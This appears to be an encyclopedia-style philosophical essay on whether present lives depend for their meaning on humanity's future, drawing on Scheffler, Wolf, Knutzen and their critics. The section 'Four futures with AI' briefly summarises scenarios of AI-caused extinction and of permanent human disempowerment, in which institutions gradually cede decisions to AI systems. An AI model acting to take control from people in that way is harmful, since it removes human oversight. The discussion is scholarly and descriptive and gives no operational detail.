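# Whether the meaning of human life depends on the future of civilisation, and what follows for AI development

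## What it means to say that present lives depend on the future

Some philosophers hold that the value or meaning of a life lived now depends partly on what happens to humanity after that life has ended. This idea matters for the development of artificial intelligence (AI) because some researchers think advanced AI systems could cause human extinction or do lasting harm to later generations. If these philosophers are right, such a disaster would also make the lives of people alive today less valuable or meaningful, even if it happened after they died.

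Medical research is a common example. Suppose a woman has spent twenty years working towards a cure for cancer. She is good at the work and loves it, and she has never expected to see the cure herself. Then she learns that humanity will end soon after her death. She will live a normal lifespan and her laboratory will stay open. What, if anything, has her work lost?

In *The Afterlife*, Samuel Scheffler (2012) gave two reasons why such news would affect cancer research especially badly. A cure may be a long way off, so a shortened future makes finding one much less likely. And most of a cure's value lies in the people it would save over many years, so even one found tomorrow would do little good. The researcher's own death has neither effect, and she was willing to do the work knowing that she would probably die before it succeeded. In a radio interview, Central Florida Public Media's *A Philosopher's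 Afterlife* (2013), Scheffler guessed that a researcher who heard such news would quite likely stop finding the work meaningful.

That guess is about what she would feel. Whether the work would be less meaningful is a separate question, and answering it requires an account of what meaning is.

### Meaning in a person's life

Philosophers use "meaning in life" for a kind of value that a person's life can have and that is good for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* (2007, last revised June 2026) reports wide agreement that it comes in degrees. So the researcher might lose some meaning because of the bad news and still keep a good deal.

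In an influential account, *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, Susan Wolf (2007) holds that meaning arises from "actively engaging in projects of worth". A person must care about something that deserves it and be able to do something about it. More briefly, Wolf says that meaning arises when "subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness".

Wolf thinks that neither loving an activity nor doing some good through it is enough alone to make a life meaningful. In the Greek myth, the gods condemn Sisyphus to roll a stone up a hill for ever, and each time it rolls back down. The philosopher Richard Taylor imagined that the gods take pity and put a substance in his veins that makes him love rolling stones. Taylor thought this turned a wretched life into a very good one. Wolf disagrees because the task still achieves nothing, even though it no longer bores Sisyphus. She then changes the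 story so that the rolling stone, unknown to him, scares off vultures that would otherwise attack a nearby community. His labour now does some good, but he does not care about that good, and Wolf doubts that it adds any meaning to his life.

Wolf uses "objective" in the fairly modest sense that people can be wrong about the worth of what they do. A cult member may see worth in obedience where there is none, and Tolstoy for a time could not see the value of his own books. Wolf admits that she has no satisfactory theory of what makes such judgements true, and calls this an unsolved problem in philosophy. The lack of a theory will be a problem later, because people who disagree about whether cancer research is still worth doing when humanity is about to end are disagreeing about this kind of worth.

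Before the news arrives, the researcher easily meets all of Wolf's conditions, but it is harder to say how much success they require. Wolf speaks in passing of people who are "somewhat successfully engaged" in worthwhile projects. A course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019) on another of her essays includes the "bankrupt" life among those that seem to lack meaning. One example is a scientist whose life's work becomes useless when someone else announces a breakthrough weeks before her own research would have produced the same result. Nothing was wrong with her devotion or her choice of problem, so if her life is less meaningful, events outside a person's control can take meaning away. Yet Wolf's account concerns the quality of a contribution rather than its size, and she writes that people who are upset that they cannot make a big and lasting mark on the universe "will just have to get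 over it". It is therefore unclear whether, on her view, the researcher needs a long human future or only a worthwhile problem and some progress on it.

Meaning differs from happiness. Robert Nozick imagined an "experience machine" that would feed a person pleasant experiences for a lifetime. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such a life could surely be happy, but that very few people think it likely to be meaningful. Writing a book or caring for a sick friend can be meaningful even when it brings more strain than pleasure. If the news makes the researcher miserable, she loses happiness, and her colleagues could prevent that by keeping the news from her. It is much less obvious that they would also protect the meaning of her work.

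Meaning also differs from moral goodness. The researcher, for example, is no worse a person after hearing the news. A person can add meaning to her life by becoming an excellent dancer, which is not a moral achievement. Wolf's example is a parent who stays up all night sewing a daughter's Halloween costume out of love, without thinking it a duty or expecting to gain from it. Nyholm and Rüther (2023), in *Meaning in Life in AI Ethics*, report that most ethicists in the field think moral conduct affects how meaningful a life is, and that some speak of "anti-meaning", which is to meaning what misery is to happiness. But the field agrees that morality does not account for all of a life's meaning.

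The older question about the meaning *of* life is whether humanity as a whole has a point. Most philosophers now leave it aside and ask about individual lives. Collective meaning falls between the two. It is the same kind of value that an individual life can have, but ascribed to human history or to a shared project such as the long effort against cancer. If that effort stops unfinished, it may lose some of its meaning, but whether each person who took part also loses some is a separate question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have hardly explored whether a group smaller than the species can have meaning beyond what its members have.

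### Three readings of the dependence claim

The dependence claim is that the value or meaning of present lives depends partly on humanity's future. People who accept this claim can mean quite different things by it. Scheffler distinguishes attitudinal, justificatory and evaluative versions, which correspond closely to the readings set out here.

On the attitude reading, the claim is that people who believed humanity was about to end would, psychologically, stop finding many activities worthwhile. The researcher would see less reason to go to the laboratory. A failed experiment would no longer frustrate her much, and she would begin to doubt that the work was worth doing. Evidence about how people react could in principle confirm or refute this claim, but Scheffler relies on conjecture and grants that it is hard to verify guesses about how people would react to such a strange situation.

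The justification reading adds that she would be *right* to lose confidence in her work. This is a much stronger claim than the attitude reading, because people often lose heart without good reason, or carry on out of habit when the reason has gone. Scheffler accepts that everyone might despair at the news and be mistaken to do so. He finds such a mistake implausible for cancer research, where the goal itself would be out of reach, but is less certain about purely intellectual work.

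On the outcome reading, later events partly determine how meaningful her life was, whether or not anyone knows it. If doctors sixty years after her death cure patients with a treatment built on her results, her life was more meaningful than if nobody had survived to use those results, even though she lived the same days in both cases.

Scheffler imagines that the researcher could take a drug that would make her falsely believe that humanity will go on. Her enthusiasm would return. He thinks most people would consider this worse than giving her a real human future, and they might say that the drug only made her work seem to matter. If so, people already assume that their activities depend on humanity actually having a future, and that believing in one is not enough. As Scheffler recognises, this shows at most that people accept the stronger versions of the claim, not that those versions are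 true.

Two changes to the story make the differences easier to see. In one, a source the researcher has every reason to trust tells her, wrongly, that humanity's end is coming. She loses heart, but humanity flourishes and others finish what she began. The attitude reading fits what happened to her. On the justification reading as stated here, she was right to lose confidence, given what she had reason to believe. (Scheffler's own wording ties good reasons to the actual future, so on his version she would be mistaken but blameless.) On the outcome reading, her work lost nothing, because humanity did not end.

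In the other version nobody warns her. She works happily until she dies, and humanity ends a month later. Only the outcome reading implies that the extinction made her life less meaningful. An AI catastrophe that came without warning would resemble this case, so anyone who thinks it would damage the lives of people already dead has to defend the outcome reading. The attitude and justification readings concern people who see the end coming. How far these readings apply today depends on how likely people think a catastrophe is and how likely they ought to think it is. Neither reading includes an account of how a ten per cent chance of extinction should affect people's confidence in their work.

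A philosopher's general theory of meaning affects how easy the outcome reading is to accept. Nyholm and Rüther distinguish theories that tie meaning to results from theories that stress features of the action, such as the intention to take up something worthwhile. Someone who holds the first kind of theory can easily also count results that arrive after death. On the second kind, the researcher may already have done everything that meaning requires. If, as Taylor thinks, loving the activity is enough, her loss of heart would itself be the loss of meaning, and later events would make no difference.

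### Four futures with AI

In the researcher's story, the only alternative to a normal human future is no human future, but with AI there are more possibilities. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish between human extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which people can never recover, and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose for good any real influence over where civilisation is going. They treat these as possibilities that need explaining, not as forecasts, and give no probabilities.

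For the dependence claim it helps to sort AI futures by what they leave of the things a present life might depend on.

In the future of extinction there are no patients, and nobody to remember that there was ever a search for a cure.

In the future where people survive without controlling events, they may be numerous and prosperous, but AI systems decide the large questions and people have no realistic way to take back that power. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how this could happen without any disaster, as people and institutions hand over one decision after another, each time for sensible reasons. There would still be cancer patients, and perhaps a cure, but a machine might have found it without using the researcher's results.

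In the future where humanity survives with lasting harm, people live much worse lives because of what others did earlier. Examples are an unrecoverable collapse and lasting environmental damage, including any from making and running AI systems. The researcher's papers might survive in a world where no hospital could use them.

In a good future, people live well and keep a say in what happens, and her work can lead to treatments that people use. AI may well have helped.

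Real futures could combine these features, since people could lose control and live badly too.

An *existential catastrophe* differs from human extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 definition, quoted in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, covers outcomes that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A lasting dystopia would qualify, and *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* points out that some dystopias could arrive with little or no bloodshed. The end of *Homo sapiens* might not qualify if worthwhile successors carried on, because, according to *Are existential risks just about humanity?*, the potential at stake also belongs to humanity's descendants. Sienicki and Sienicki count extinction as existential only on the assumption that it would also end humanity's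 wider prospects. Environmental damage that people repaired after three centuries would be terrible for those who lived through it, but it would not be an existential catastrophe because it would not be permanent.

Even specialists have not settled on a definition of existential catastrophe. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) asks, among other things, whether to define it as a loss of expected value, meaning the average value of possible futures weighted by their probability, or as a loss of potential. An event that made the best futures very unlikely but still possible could count as a catastrophe under the first definition but not the second.

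If the researcher's work depends on there being future patients, extinction would remove them, but disempowerment might not. If it depends on people continuing to direct their own history, either would be a loss to her. So an argument that present lives depend on there being later people does not by itself show that they depend on avoiding every existential catastrophe.

Philosophers take four positions on these questions. Scheffler holds that many of the things people now do matter as they do only if humanity has a future. A second position is that human history as a whole has a meaning, which present lives share in and later generations can still make or spoil. A third, which draws on the idea of anti-meaning, is that work that does lasting harm to later people can be worse than meaningless, even if it was absorbing at the time. The fourth rejects the dependence claim and holds that present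 lives keep their meaning whatever comes later. Timmerman is among the philosophers who dispute Scheffler's argument.

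## The view that present activities need a human future

Scheffler gave the fullest statement of his argument in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013). According to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, the book combines his two 2012 Berkeley lectures with a paper from the year before. By "the afterlife" he means only that other people will go on living after one's own death. He calls this the *collective afterlife* to distinguish it from the personal survival that many religions promise, which he does not believe in. He argues that people rely on the collective afterlife far more than they notice, because they almost never have reason to doubt it.

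When Scheffler writes about what "we" would feel, he means himself and anyone who shares his attitudes, primarily people who, like him, expect no life after death. On his account, a person who values an activity believes that it is worthwhile and treats it as a source of reasons to act. How the activity goes also affects her feelings, and those feelings seem to her warranted. So someone can believe that chess is worthwhile without valuing it. Scheffler's prediction covers belief, reasons and feelings together, but a person might lose one and keep the others.

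### The doomsday and infertility scenarios

Scheffler asks his readers to suppose that they will live a normal lifespan, but that a giant asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He thinks few people would be indifferent just because they would already be dead. Nor would many try to work out whether the end of all torture and misery makes up for the end of all love and creativity, although the answer is not obvious. He infers that people care about things outside their own experience, and that they want the particular people and practices they value to last, rather than simply wanting the best total outcome. He calls this a conservative element in valuing.

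But the asteroid also kills everyone's children and friends, and horror at that might explain the whole reaction. So Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), set in 2021, when no human has been born for more than twenty-five years. Everyone alive can still have a normal lifespan, and there are no identifiable victims, because the missing people never exist. If readers still find the prospect terrible, fear for their loved ones cannot be the reason. Scheffler admits that attachment to particular nations and traditions could still explain part of the reaction, since these would die out sooner than they otherwise would.

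James imagines an apathetic world. People lose interest even in sex, and the British government opens "national porn shops" in the hope of reviving it. People lavish attention on dolls and pets because there are no babies. Scheffler finds the general picture plausible but grants that a novelist's guesses have no special authority. Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the “Afterlife”*, points out that the breakdown in the novel also has other causes, such as people hoarding goods because no younger generation will look after them in old age. In Alfonso Cuarón's 2006 film version, a child is finally born, but the factions go on fighting.

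Scheffler anticipated the objection that people would despair only because they feared neglect in old age. If that were true, people could face the end of humanity as calmly as they now face their own deaths, provided that well-programmed robots could keep the last old people comfortable. He finds that incredible. He gives a similar answer to the suggestion that James's characters despair only because they grew up expecting humanity to continue. He thinks that people who had always known they were the last generation would lack confidence in their activities from the start. Both answers rest on his sense of what people would feel, since there is no last generation to ask.

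### Which activities would suffer, and why

Scheffler calls his prediction about the infertile world the *afterlife conjecture*. He predicts that people would "lose confidence in the value of many sorts of activities", cease to see reason to engage in many familiar pursuits, and become "emotionally detached" from many of them. These three parts match his account of valuing. The conjecture does not cover all activities, and Scheffler does not think his argument needs an exact list, but he thinks different activities would suffer for different reasons.

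Scheffler uses cancer research as his model for work that aims at a distant goal. The same reasoning applies to making buildings safe in earthquakes, and to much political reform and environmental protection. Scheffler agrees that people obviously drop a goal they know they cannot reach, but he finds it surprising how many people ordinarily devote themselves to goals that they expect others to reach after they are dead.

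Art and scholarship often have no practical goal, but artists and scholars usually have an audience in mind. That audience would remain for only a short time after the news came. Scheffler says it is not obvious whether historians and composers would carry on. Altshuler (2020), in *The Significance of Future Generations*, is more confident that they would struggle. A book or a symphony takes long, hard work, and he thinks an artist could still find creation fulfilling but lose the motivation to finish.

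Other activities consist partly of handing something on. Altshuler's examples include rabbinical study, stamp collecting and Cajun cooking. Someone who has just started brewing beer for fun loses little if there will be no brewers in a hundred years. Someone who has brewed for decades and taught younger brewers loses more, because she usually wants the craft to continue. Work for the future of a nation or community would fail too if humanity had no future. People would also lose the comfort that membership of such groups gives them. Scheffler suggests that it can make the future seem like a party they must leave early rather than a room full of strangers.

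Scheffler's boldest suggestion is that humanity's approaching end might weaken even pleasures that seem to need no future, such as reading *The Catcher in the Rye* or eating an excellent meal. One reason is that the prospect would depress people and leave them with less capacity for enthusiasm about anything. Another is that people think of good food and good books as parts of a good life, and they may think of a life as having a place in a chain of generations. Without that chain, he says, nobody can take it for granted that the same things would make a life good.

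Scheffler's argument is much weaker for dinner than for cancer research, because the researcher can say exactly what goal she has lost, while the diner cannot point to anything missing from the meal. Scheffler himself expects people's reactions to vary more about dinner, and someone could reject that part of his argument while accepting what he says about goals, audiences and traditions. That person would still accept the dependence claim, but for fewer activities.

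Scheffler also accepts some exceptions outright. People in severe pain would still want it to stop. Friendship would probably keep much of its importance, though friends also draw on interests outside the friendship, and many of those would have faded. The loss of a human future would itself still matter to the people facing it. His oddest example is a Monopoly player who wants to put a hotel on her property. News of extinction cannot make that ambition pointless, because it never had a point outside the game. Yet part of the pleasure of games is relief from things that really matter, and he wonders whether people would still want that relief when so little mattered. He and critics such as Wolf and Timmerman disagree mainly about how much these exceptions add up to. The critics think that a good deal of meaning would be left.

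### From losing heart to being right to lose heart

The afterlife conjecture is a version of the attitude reading. To get from there to the justification reading, Scheffler first distinguishes causes from reasons. A mineral deficiency might make people lose confidence in everything they do, but no one would regard it as a reason to think their work worthless. They would regard the end of humanity as such a reason. So besides feeling less, they would judge that their activities had become less valuable, which means they had always taken the value of those activities to depend on a future. Their preference for a real future over a comforting drug supports the same conclusion.

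Scheffler thinks these beliefs would probably be true of cancer research and of projects to keep a community going. He is less sure about intellectual work. His examples are a historian who was going to study Bulgarian military history and a political philosopher who was about to write one more article on John Rawls's theory of justice. Both lose confidence in their work when they hear the news. Scheffler finds it "tempting" to say they have discovered that the value of their work depends, more than they had realised, on its place in a continuing history.

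But people who lost interest in their work on learning that humanity would end might only be depressed. Depression also makes people think their work is worthless, even when they have learned nothing new about it. In *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, Timmerman therefore separates how people ought to react from how they would react. The claim that their loss of interest would be justified is strongest where Scheffler can name the goal, audience or successor that an activity has lost, and weakest for simple pleasures, where his own explanation is partly a general lowering of mood.

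A defender could fill this gap by explaining why an activity needs successors. Altshuler finds two twentieth-century writers who tried. The political thinker Hans Morgenthau published "Death in the Nuclear Age" in 1961, when American magazines were running cheerful stories about families who would leave their bunkers a few days after a nuclear attack and start rebuilding. Morgenthau thought that people who no longer believe in personal immortality look for a substitute in what they leave behind, whether an empire or a piece of handicraft. A nuclear war would destroy these works along with the civilisation in which they made sense, and no historians would remain to remember anyone. People would have only their biological lives. On this account, the wish for a human future is ultimately a wish to survive one's own death, which is not how Scheffler sees it. Altshuler challenges him on this in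 *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*, questioning whether a concern for humanity's survival really reveals limits to egoism.

Simone de Beauvoir, the French existentialist, wrote during the Nazi occupation. She asked why people should take up projects at all, since a project seems important only until it is complete, and then the person has to begin again. As Altshuler reads her, neither serving God nor serving humanity answers the question, because people must interpret God's will for themselves and anyone who works for some people works against others. Her answer is that every finished project is a "point of departure" for somebody else. An engineer builds a bridge in the hope that others will use it, and this hope is part of taking up the project.

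On Beauvoir's view, others must be able to take up a project, but they need not do so. They are free, so some will refuse, and some will put the work to uses its maker would have hated. If she is right, a book still has a point when later generations ignore it, but not if nobody could ever read it. This gives the historian and the philosopher a reason for their loss of confidence that is more than a mood. It also raises the question of why being available to others should make a project meaningful if the maker's own commitment cannot. Altshuler replies on her behalf that commitment is already directed towards other people, but this will satisfy only readers who find it true of their own commitments.

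### Four reasons to care about later generations

If present activities need a human future, people have a reason other than charity to protect that future. Scheffler (2018) develops this idea in *Why worry about future generations?*. In the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics' *2015 Lectures* (2015), he complains that philosophers mostly write as if the main reason to care about later people were beneficence, meaning the duty or wish to do good. He does not deny that beneficence plays a part, but he adds four other kinds of reason.

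*Reasons of interest* come directly from the earlier book. If many worthwhile activities would lose their value without later generations, people alive now would be worse off without those generations. Meijers and Wolters (2020), in *Samuel Scheffler, Why Worry About Future Generations?*, list Scheffler's examples: long projects such as medical research, the preservation of cultural heritage, and work that helps people understand human societies and what might become of them.

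*Reasons of love* rest on a love of humanity that Scheffler thinks many people have, perhaps without noticing. They would be sad for humanity's sake to learn of its coming extinction, and not only because it would cut their own projects short. He adds that people would hardly devote their lives to work whose benefits arrive after their deaths if they did not already care about those who will receive them.

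*Reasons of valuation* concern everything else that people value. Singing, jokes, family celebrations and acts of kindness would all end with humanity, and so would valuing itself. As he puts it, "the future of humanity is the future of value". Because valuing has a conservative element, anyone who values these things has reason to want them to continue.

*Reasons of reciprocity* are the most surprising, since later people can do nothing for anyone alive today. Scheffler replies that present people still depend on later generations for the value of their activities and for their peace of mind, just as later generations depend on present people for their existence and living conditions. He argues that someone who thinks it right to return benefits should be moved by this as well. Meijers and Wolters find it "a bit elusive" how such a reason could be non-moral.

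Of the four kinds of reason, only those of interest and reciprocity rest on the dependence claim, and they disappear if present activities would be just as valuable without a human future. A person could think that her own life would be fully meaningful in an infertile world and still have reasons of love and valuation, because she loves humanity or wants there to be singing after she dies.

Greaves makes a sharper criticism in *Scheffler, Samuel. Why Worry About Future Generations?*. She compares Scheffler's reasons with what she calls the standard account. On this broadly utilitarian account, future people's welfare counts as much as anyone's, and there could be an enormous number of them. If there would be ten quadrillion, an estimate she considers fairly conservative, adding one in ten million to the chance of imminent extinction is roughly as bad as an event that kills a tenth of the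 population over the next century. This is a *welfare-based reason* to protect the future, whereas a *meaning-based reason* rests on the meaning that lives or shared projects would lose without that future.

Greaves thinks that reasons of interest face a dilemma. If they are reasons of self-interest, it is "somewhat grotesque" to dwell on how satisfying people find their own work when quadrillions of lives are at stake. Scheffler rejects that interpretation and says that people have an interest in the survival of later generations partly because those generations matter to them. Greaves replies that the interest then adds nothing to people's love of humanity, or else nothing to the fact that future people matter. She also objects to the appeal to love and valuation, because telling people that they love humanity doesn't explain why they should.

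She also doubts the dependence claim itself. If later generations will exist, a life that contributes something to them may well be better than one that ignores them, but it does not follow that present lives would be worse if there were no later generations. The satisfaction people get from helping the future is evidence for the first claim, but Scheffler needs the second. His scenarios are meant to support the second claim, but they rely on people's reactions, which are uncertain evidence.

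Meijers and Wolters are troubled less by the self-interest in Scheffler's reasons than by how little weight those reasons carry. The values of rich people could provide real reasons to end global poverty, but those reasons would be trivial beside the badness of poverty. They suggest a way to strengthen Scheffler's reasons. If justice requires people to protect one another's ability to live worthwhile lives, and that ability depends on there being later generations, then people owe it to their *contemporaries* to protect the future. Recklessly endangering humanity would wrong people alive today, even if the disaster came after they had died. This would give the dependence claim moral force without any theory of what the living owe to the unborn.

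Scheffler's aims for these reasons have become fairly practical. In *Meaning and Value Across the Generations* (2021), he sees too little motivation to tackle climate change and nuclear proliferation, and he offers these reasons in addition to moral ones.

### How long a future must last

Humanity will end some day. If its end thirty days after one's death would make so much of life lose its value, it is not clear why its end in a billion years would not do the same. In Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*, the nine-year-old Alvy Singer has stopped doing his homework because he has read that the universe is expanding and will eventually break apart. A doctor tells him that this will not happen for billions of years.

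Scheffler agrees that Alvy's refusal is comical, but admits that if the universe were going to end shortly after Alvy's own death, the boy "might have a point". On his account, people need humanity to survive for a healthy and indefinitely long time after them. He is not sure they have a reason to draw the line there. He guesses that nobody knows how to fit a billion years into the kind of thinking people use to judge what matters in daily life.

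This may well be true as a description of people's attitudes, but it does not show that Alvy is wrong. A child who had somehow grasped the timescale could say that everyone else stays calm only because they cannot grasp it. Scheffler needs to answer that objection on the justification reading, but not on the attitude reading.

In "Is Life a Ponzi Scheme?", his 2014 review of the book for Boston Review, the philosopher Mark Johnston argued that mere survival is not enough to keep people from despair. If the human future consisted of gangster families fighting across the galaxy, or of people kept docile as food for aliens, he would find it at least as demoralising as no future at all. So he thinks anyone who holds that present lives need a human future ought to accept the stronger claim that people can live "value-laden" lives, full of things they rightly value, only if some later people do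 too.

The last generation has no successors, so by this rule their lives are not value-laden. The generation before them then has no value-laden successors, so its lives are not value-laden either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier generation. Only an endless future could prevent this, just as a Ponzi scheme, which pays early investors with later investors' money, lasts only while new investors arrive. Since humanity will end, it would follow that nobody has ever lived a value-laden life. Johnston considers this absurd and concludes that present value depends on the future much less than Scheffler thinks. In his view, enough of that value, such as the joy of a meal or a conversation, does not depend on later people.

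The reasoning is valid, so a defender of Scheffler has to reject the stronger claim, and there are two ways to do so. John Danaher, in a commentary for IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies), proposes that the next generation's value only partly determines this one's. Suppose, for example, that each generation has 40 units of value from sources that need no future, and adds half of whatever the next generation has. The last generation then has 40, the one before it 60, and those before them 70, 75 and so on, approaching 80. If a life needs 50 units to be value-laden, only the last generation falls short. Earlier generations lose less value because of the end of the world, and their lives can be value-laden without an endless future.

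In *Flourishing and Finitude*, Kauppinen revises what each generation needs from the next. He argues that to flourish fully, people need a realistic prospect of making a positive difference to their successors, even if those successors do not flourish themselves. The second-to-last generation can ease the lives of the last, or teach them its songs, even though the last generation has poor prospects of its own. Its work therefore still has some point, and earlier generations do better. Kauppinen accepts that the last people could not flourish fully, since they could help only one another.

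He also has an answer for Alvy. Each activity has what he calls a *meaning horizon*, the point beyond which further generations no longer affect how significant it is. Cancer research makes more sense if it will help ten generations than if it will help one, but he thinks its point is the same whether it will help a hundred or a hundred and one. He says that his commitment to anything he does would not change if humanity were going to end in three thousand years. This rests on intuition, and one could ask why one more generation of patients should count for nothing. The best answer seems to be that those patients add to the good that the research does but not to the meaning of the researcher's life. Over long periods, welfare would then keep growing after meaning had levelled off.

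A meaning-based reason to protect the future would therefore be limited in time. Johnston draws the same conclusion from the commentaries by Wolf and the philosopher Harry Frankfurt in Scheffler's book. If each person needs only a few generations to come after her, then on purely self-regarding grounds she could accept even horrible global warming, provided it came after those generations. She would need ordinary benevolence to protect the people who live later.

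Kauppinen's version also applies to a catastrophe that comes without warning. Because he asks for a realistic *prospect* of making a difference, research that helps nobody still has a point if it might very well have helped. If the catastrophe could easily not have happened, a researcher who died just before it would have lost nothing. His view is therefore closer to Beauvoir's than to the outcome reading.

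Kauppinen tests what kind of continuity the future must have by imagining a *Reset Event*, in which a natural disaster destroys every trace of human activity and kills everyone except a few babies, who are raised by friendly animals. Their descendants found new societies and may do well, but nothing that anybody did before the disaster has any effect on them. He thinks this prospect would be about as demoralising as doomsday. If so, neither the survival of the species nor its flourishing is enough to prevent demoralisation. Crocker (2021) quotes Scheffler as saying that what matters is that "the causal and temporal chain of generations should continue". The babies would continue that chain biologically, which suggests that Scheffler needs to say more about what must link the generations. Crocker, by contrast, argues that people would and should care about successors whose causal connection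 with them was quite unfamiliar.

Altshuler sees a political danger in requiring too much continuity. If one's life can have meaning only if the future carries on one's own culture, people who fear being "swamped" by immigrants seem to have a point. He answers that migration mixes cultures gradually, and that newcomers can take up what they find as well as anyone's grandchildren can.

### Humanity's end and one's own death

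Scheffler also concludes that, in certain respects, the existence of unborn strangers matters more to people than their own survival and that of everyone they love. This is the conclusion that critics have called fallacious. He reasons that everyone now alive will be dead before long, yet world leaders do not treat this as a crisis and most people carry on happily with their work. In the infertile world, nobody dies any sooner, but the absence of later people is a catastrophe.

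Hiller argues that this does not follow. In the infertile world, the people now alive will die and nobody will replace them. The combination may be catastrophic, but we cannot infer from that which part is worse. He illustrates this with invented values. Suppose people value the actual world at 10,000, the infertile world at 100, and a world in which they live for as long as humanity is likely to last, and later generations also exist, at 11,000. Their own long survival then seems to be worth 1,000 to them, and the existence of later generations 9,900. But this subtraction works only if the values of the two goods add up, and the values of goods do not always add up.

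His counterexample is a traveller who crosses a desert with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water. The apples alone would keep her alive, and so would the oranges.

| What remains | Value to the traveller | The matching human case | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apples and oranges | 110 | Present people live on, and later generations exist | 11,000 |
| Oranges only | 100 | Present people die, and later generations exist | 10,000 |
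| Neither | 0 | Present people die, and there are no later generations | 100 |
| Apples only | 100 | Present people live on, and there are no later generations | Unknown |

The last row shows that oranges and apples are worth the same, although the first three rows alone would suggest that oranges are worth ten times as much. Scheffler has no figure for the last row of the human case, so he cannot make the comparison. Hiller suspects that many people would choose to live on with their loved ones and have no successors. He also notes that people who believe in heaven, whom Scheffler leaves out of his "we", may believe in it because they would find permanent death a catastrophe.

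Johnston has separate doubts about the comparison. People love one another knowing that they will die, so they have already made some allowance for death, but no one thinks of humanity as having a natural lifespan. The end of humanity may therefore shock them more even if strangers don't matter more to them. A fair test would also have to describe both losses equally vividly. He imagines that everyone a person cares about is in a prison that a bomb will destroy in an hour. She can save them, but only if a doomsday device wipes out humanity after they have lived out their lives. This test is still unfair, because the strangers vastly outnumber her friends, so a little benevolence towards each could decide her choice. When he adjusts the numbers, he no longer knows what he would choose.

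The same problem affects a direct choice that Scheffler offers, between dying sooner with humanity surviving and living longer as the only human being on Earth. Scheffler would choose the earlier death without hesitation, but says this mostly shows how little he would want to live alone. The philosopher Niko Kolodny, who edited the book, suggested a variant of the second option in which humanity lasts until the person dies. This removes the loneliness, but the choice is still between one person's extra years and the lives of everyone who might ever live.

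Hiller and Johnston have a good case against Scheffler's comparison. He does limit it to a "very specific sense", namely that people's ability to go on valuing things depends more on humanity's survival than on their own. In that form it mainly restates the afterlife conjecture and does not rank whom people care about most.

The dependence claim does not need the ranking. Hiller thinks his argument gives further reason to believe that people do not depend on later generations for the meaning of their lives, but his own example suggests otherwise. Because people will die, they are like a traveller whose apples have already gone bad. Even if apples would have served her equally well, she cannot cross the desert without the oranges. Hiller considers the objection that what matters is what people value given that they will die, and replies that Scheffler was making a claim about their deepest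 values. If those values favour the living, he adds, people should not be very motivated to help later generations. That is a fair reply to someone who hopes to find a hidden devotion to posterity, but it does not address the cancer researcher's difficulty, which is that she will die and her work needs someone to continue it.

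## The view that human history has a meaning still to be decided

The cancer researcher needs successors because her own work is unfinished. Some philosophers think human history is unfinished too. In their view, history as a whole can be more or less meaningful, and people not yet born will help decide how meaningful it is. If they are right, extinction would be a loss even if everyone so far had lived a full life.

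### A story that stops too soon

In *On maximizing happiness*, Jonathan Bennett (1978) denied that the happiness of possible people gives anyone a reason to create them. He argued that creating a miserable person is wrong because someone will actually be miserable, not because a merely possible person is under threat. He therefore could not object to extinction on the grounds that it would prevent billions of happy lives, but he still wanted humanity to continue. He wrote that "it would be a shame if the story stopped soon", since it had been exciting and some of its long-term endeavours were incomplete. He also mentioned a possible duty to finish "important business", but ultimately treated all this as a personal preference with no principle behind it.

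In *Unfinished Business*, Jonathan Knutzen (2023) quotes these remarks and looks in them for a reason that other people should accept. The usual explanation of why extinction would be bad, which Greaves calls the standard account, is that it would prevent an enormous number of good lives. That account assumes that adding happy people makes the world better. Many philosophers doubt this because they share what John Broome called the "intuition of neutrality", the feeling that an extra happy life makes the world neither better nor worse. Someone with that intuition who still dreads extinction needs another explanation, and unfinished business might be one. Knutzen suspects that we have at least a weak reason to create a person who would live happily, so he thinks both explanations may be partly right.

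### Preserving culture and developing it

*Homo sapiens* is roughly 300,000 years old, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago, and the scientific and industrial revolutions are a few centuries old at most. Knutzen remarks that asking what chimpanzees will be like in two hundred years is not very interesting, while asking the same about humans is interesting and rather frightening. He concludes that people have barely begun to explore what human culture can do. The recent burst of change doesn't prove that a lot is left to discover, since it might soon end. But Knutzen needs only the weaker claim that people still have something left to discover, which is hard to deny.

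He uses this point to separate his view from Scheffler's. Both explain why extinction would be bad by what would happen to human culture, but Scheffler stresses people's attachment to things they already value. Knutzen objects that, as far as this attachment goes, culture "may as well" stand still for ever. If people a million years from now told the same jokes and sang the same songs as people do today, everything people are now attached to would have survived. Knutzen thinks that something would still have gone wrong, because people had stopped making progress.

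This overstates the contrast. Scheffler's best example is a researcher who wants a cure that does not yet exist, and she would hardly be content with a million years of unchanged medicine. Knutzen accepts that people take part in such projects and that Scheffler knows it. He objects that Scheffler values progress only where somebody happens to be attached to a project that aims at it. Knutzen thinks progress in a worthwhile project matters directly.

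Older writers had similar ideas. In 1767 the Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson wrote that other animals reach all the perfection their nature allows within one lifetime, while humans in each age build on what earlier ages laid down. Immanuel Kant thought that human reason could develop fully only in the species, over an immense series of generations. Many such accounts also assumed that history passes through fixed stages, that progress is more or less guaranteed, and that Europe leads the way. Knutzen rejects all three assumptions. He thinks social and moral progress has happened but could be reversed. So his reason to continue depends on expecting further change to be good on the whole, and would weaken for anyone who came to expect a long decline.

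### Why science gives a reason to continue and justice does not

Knutzen next asks which unfinished business gives humanity a reason to survive. He distinguishes *non-moral goods*, such as knowledge, friendship and beauty, which make life worth living, from *moral goods*, such as fairness and freedom from exploitation, which keep our shared life decent. He thinks only non-moral goods can explain why humanity should continue at all.

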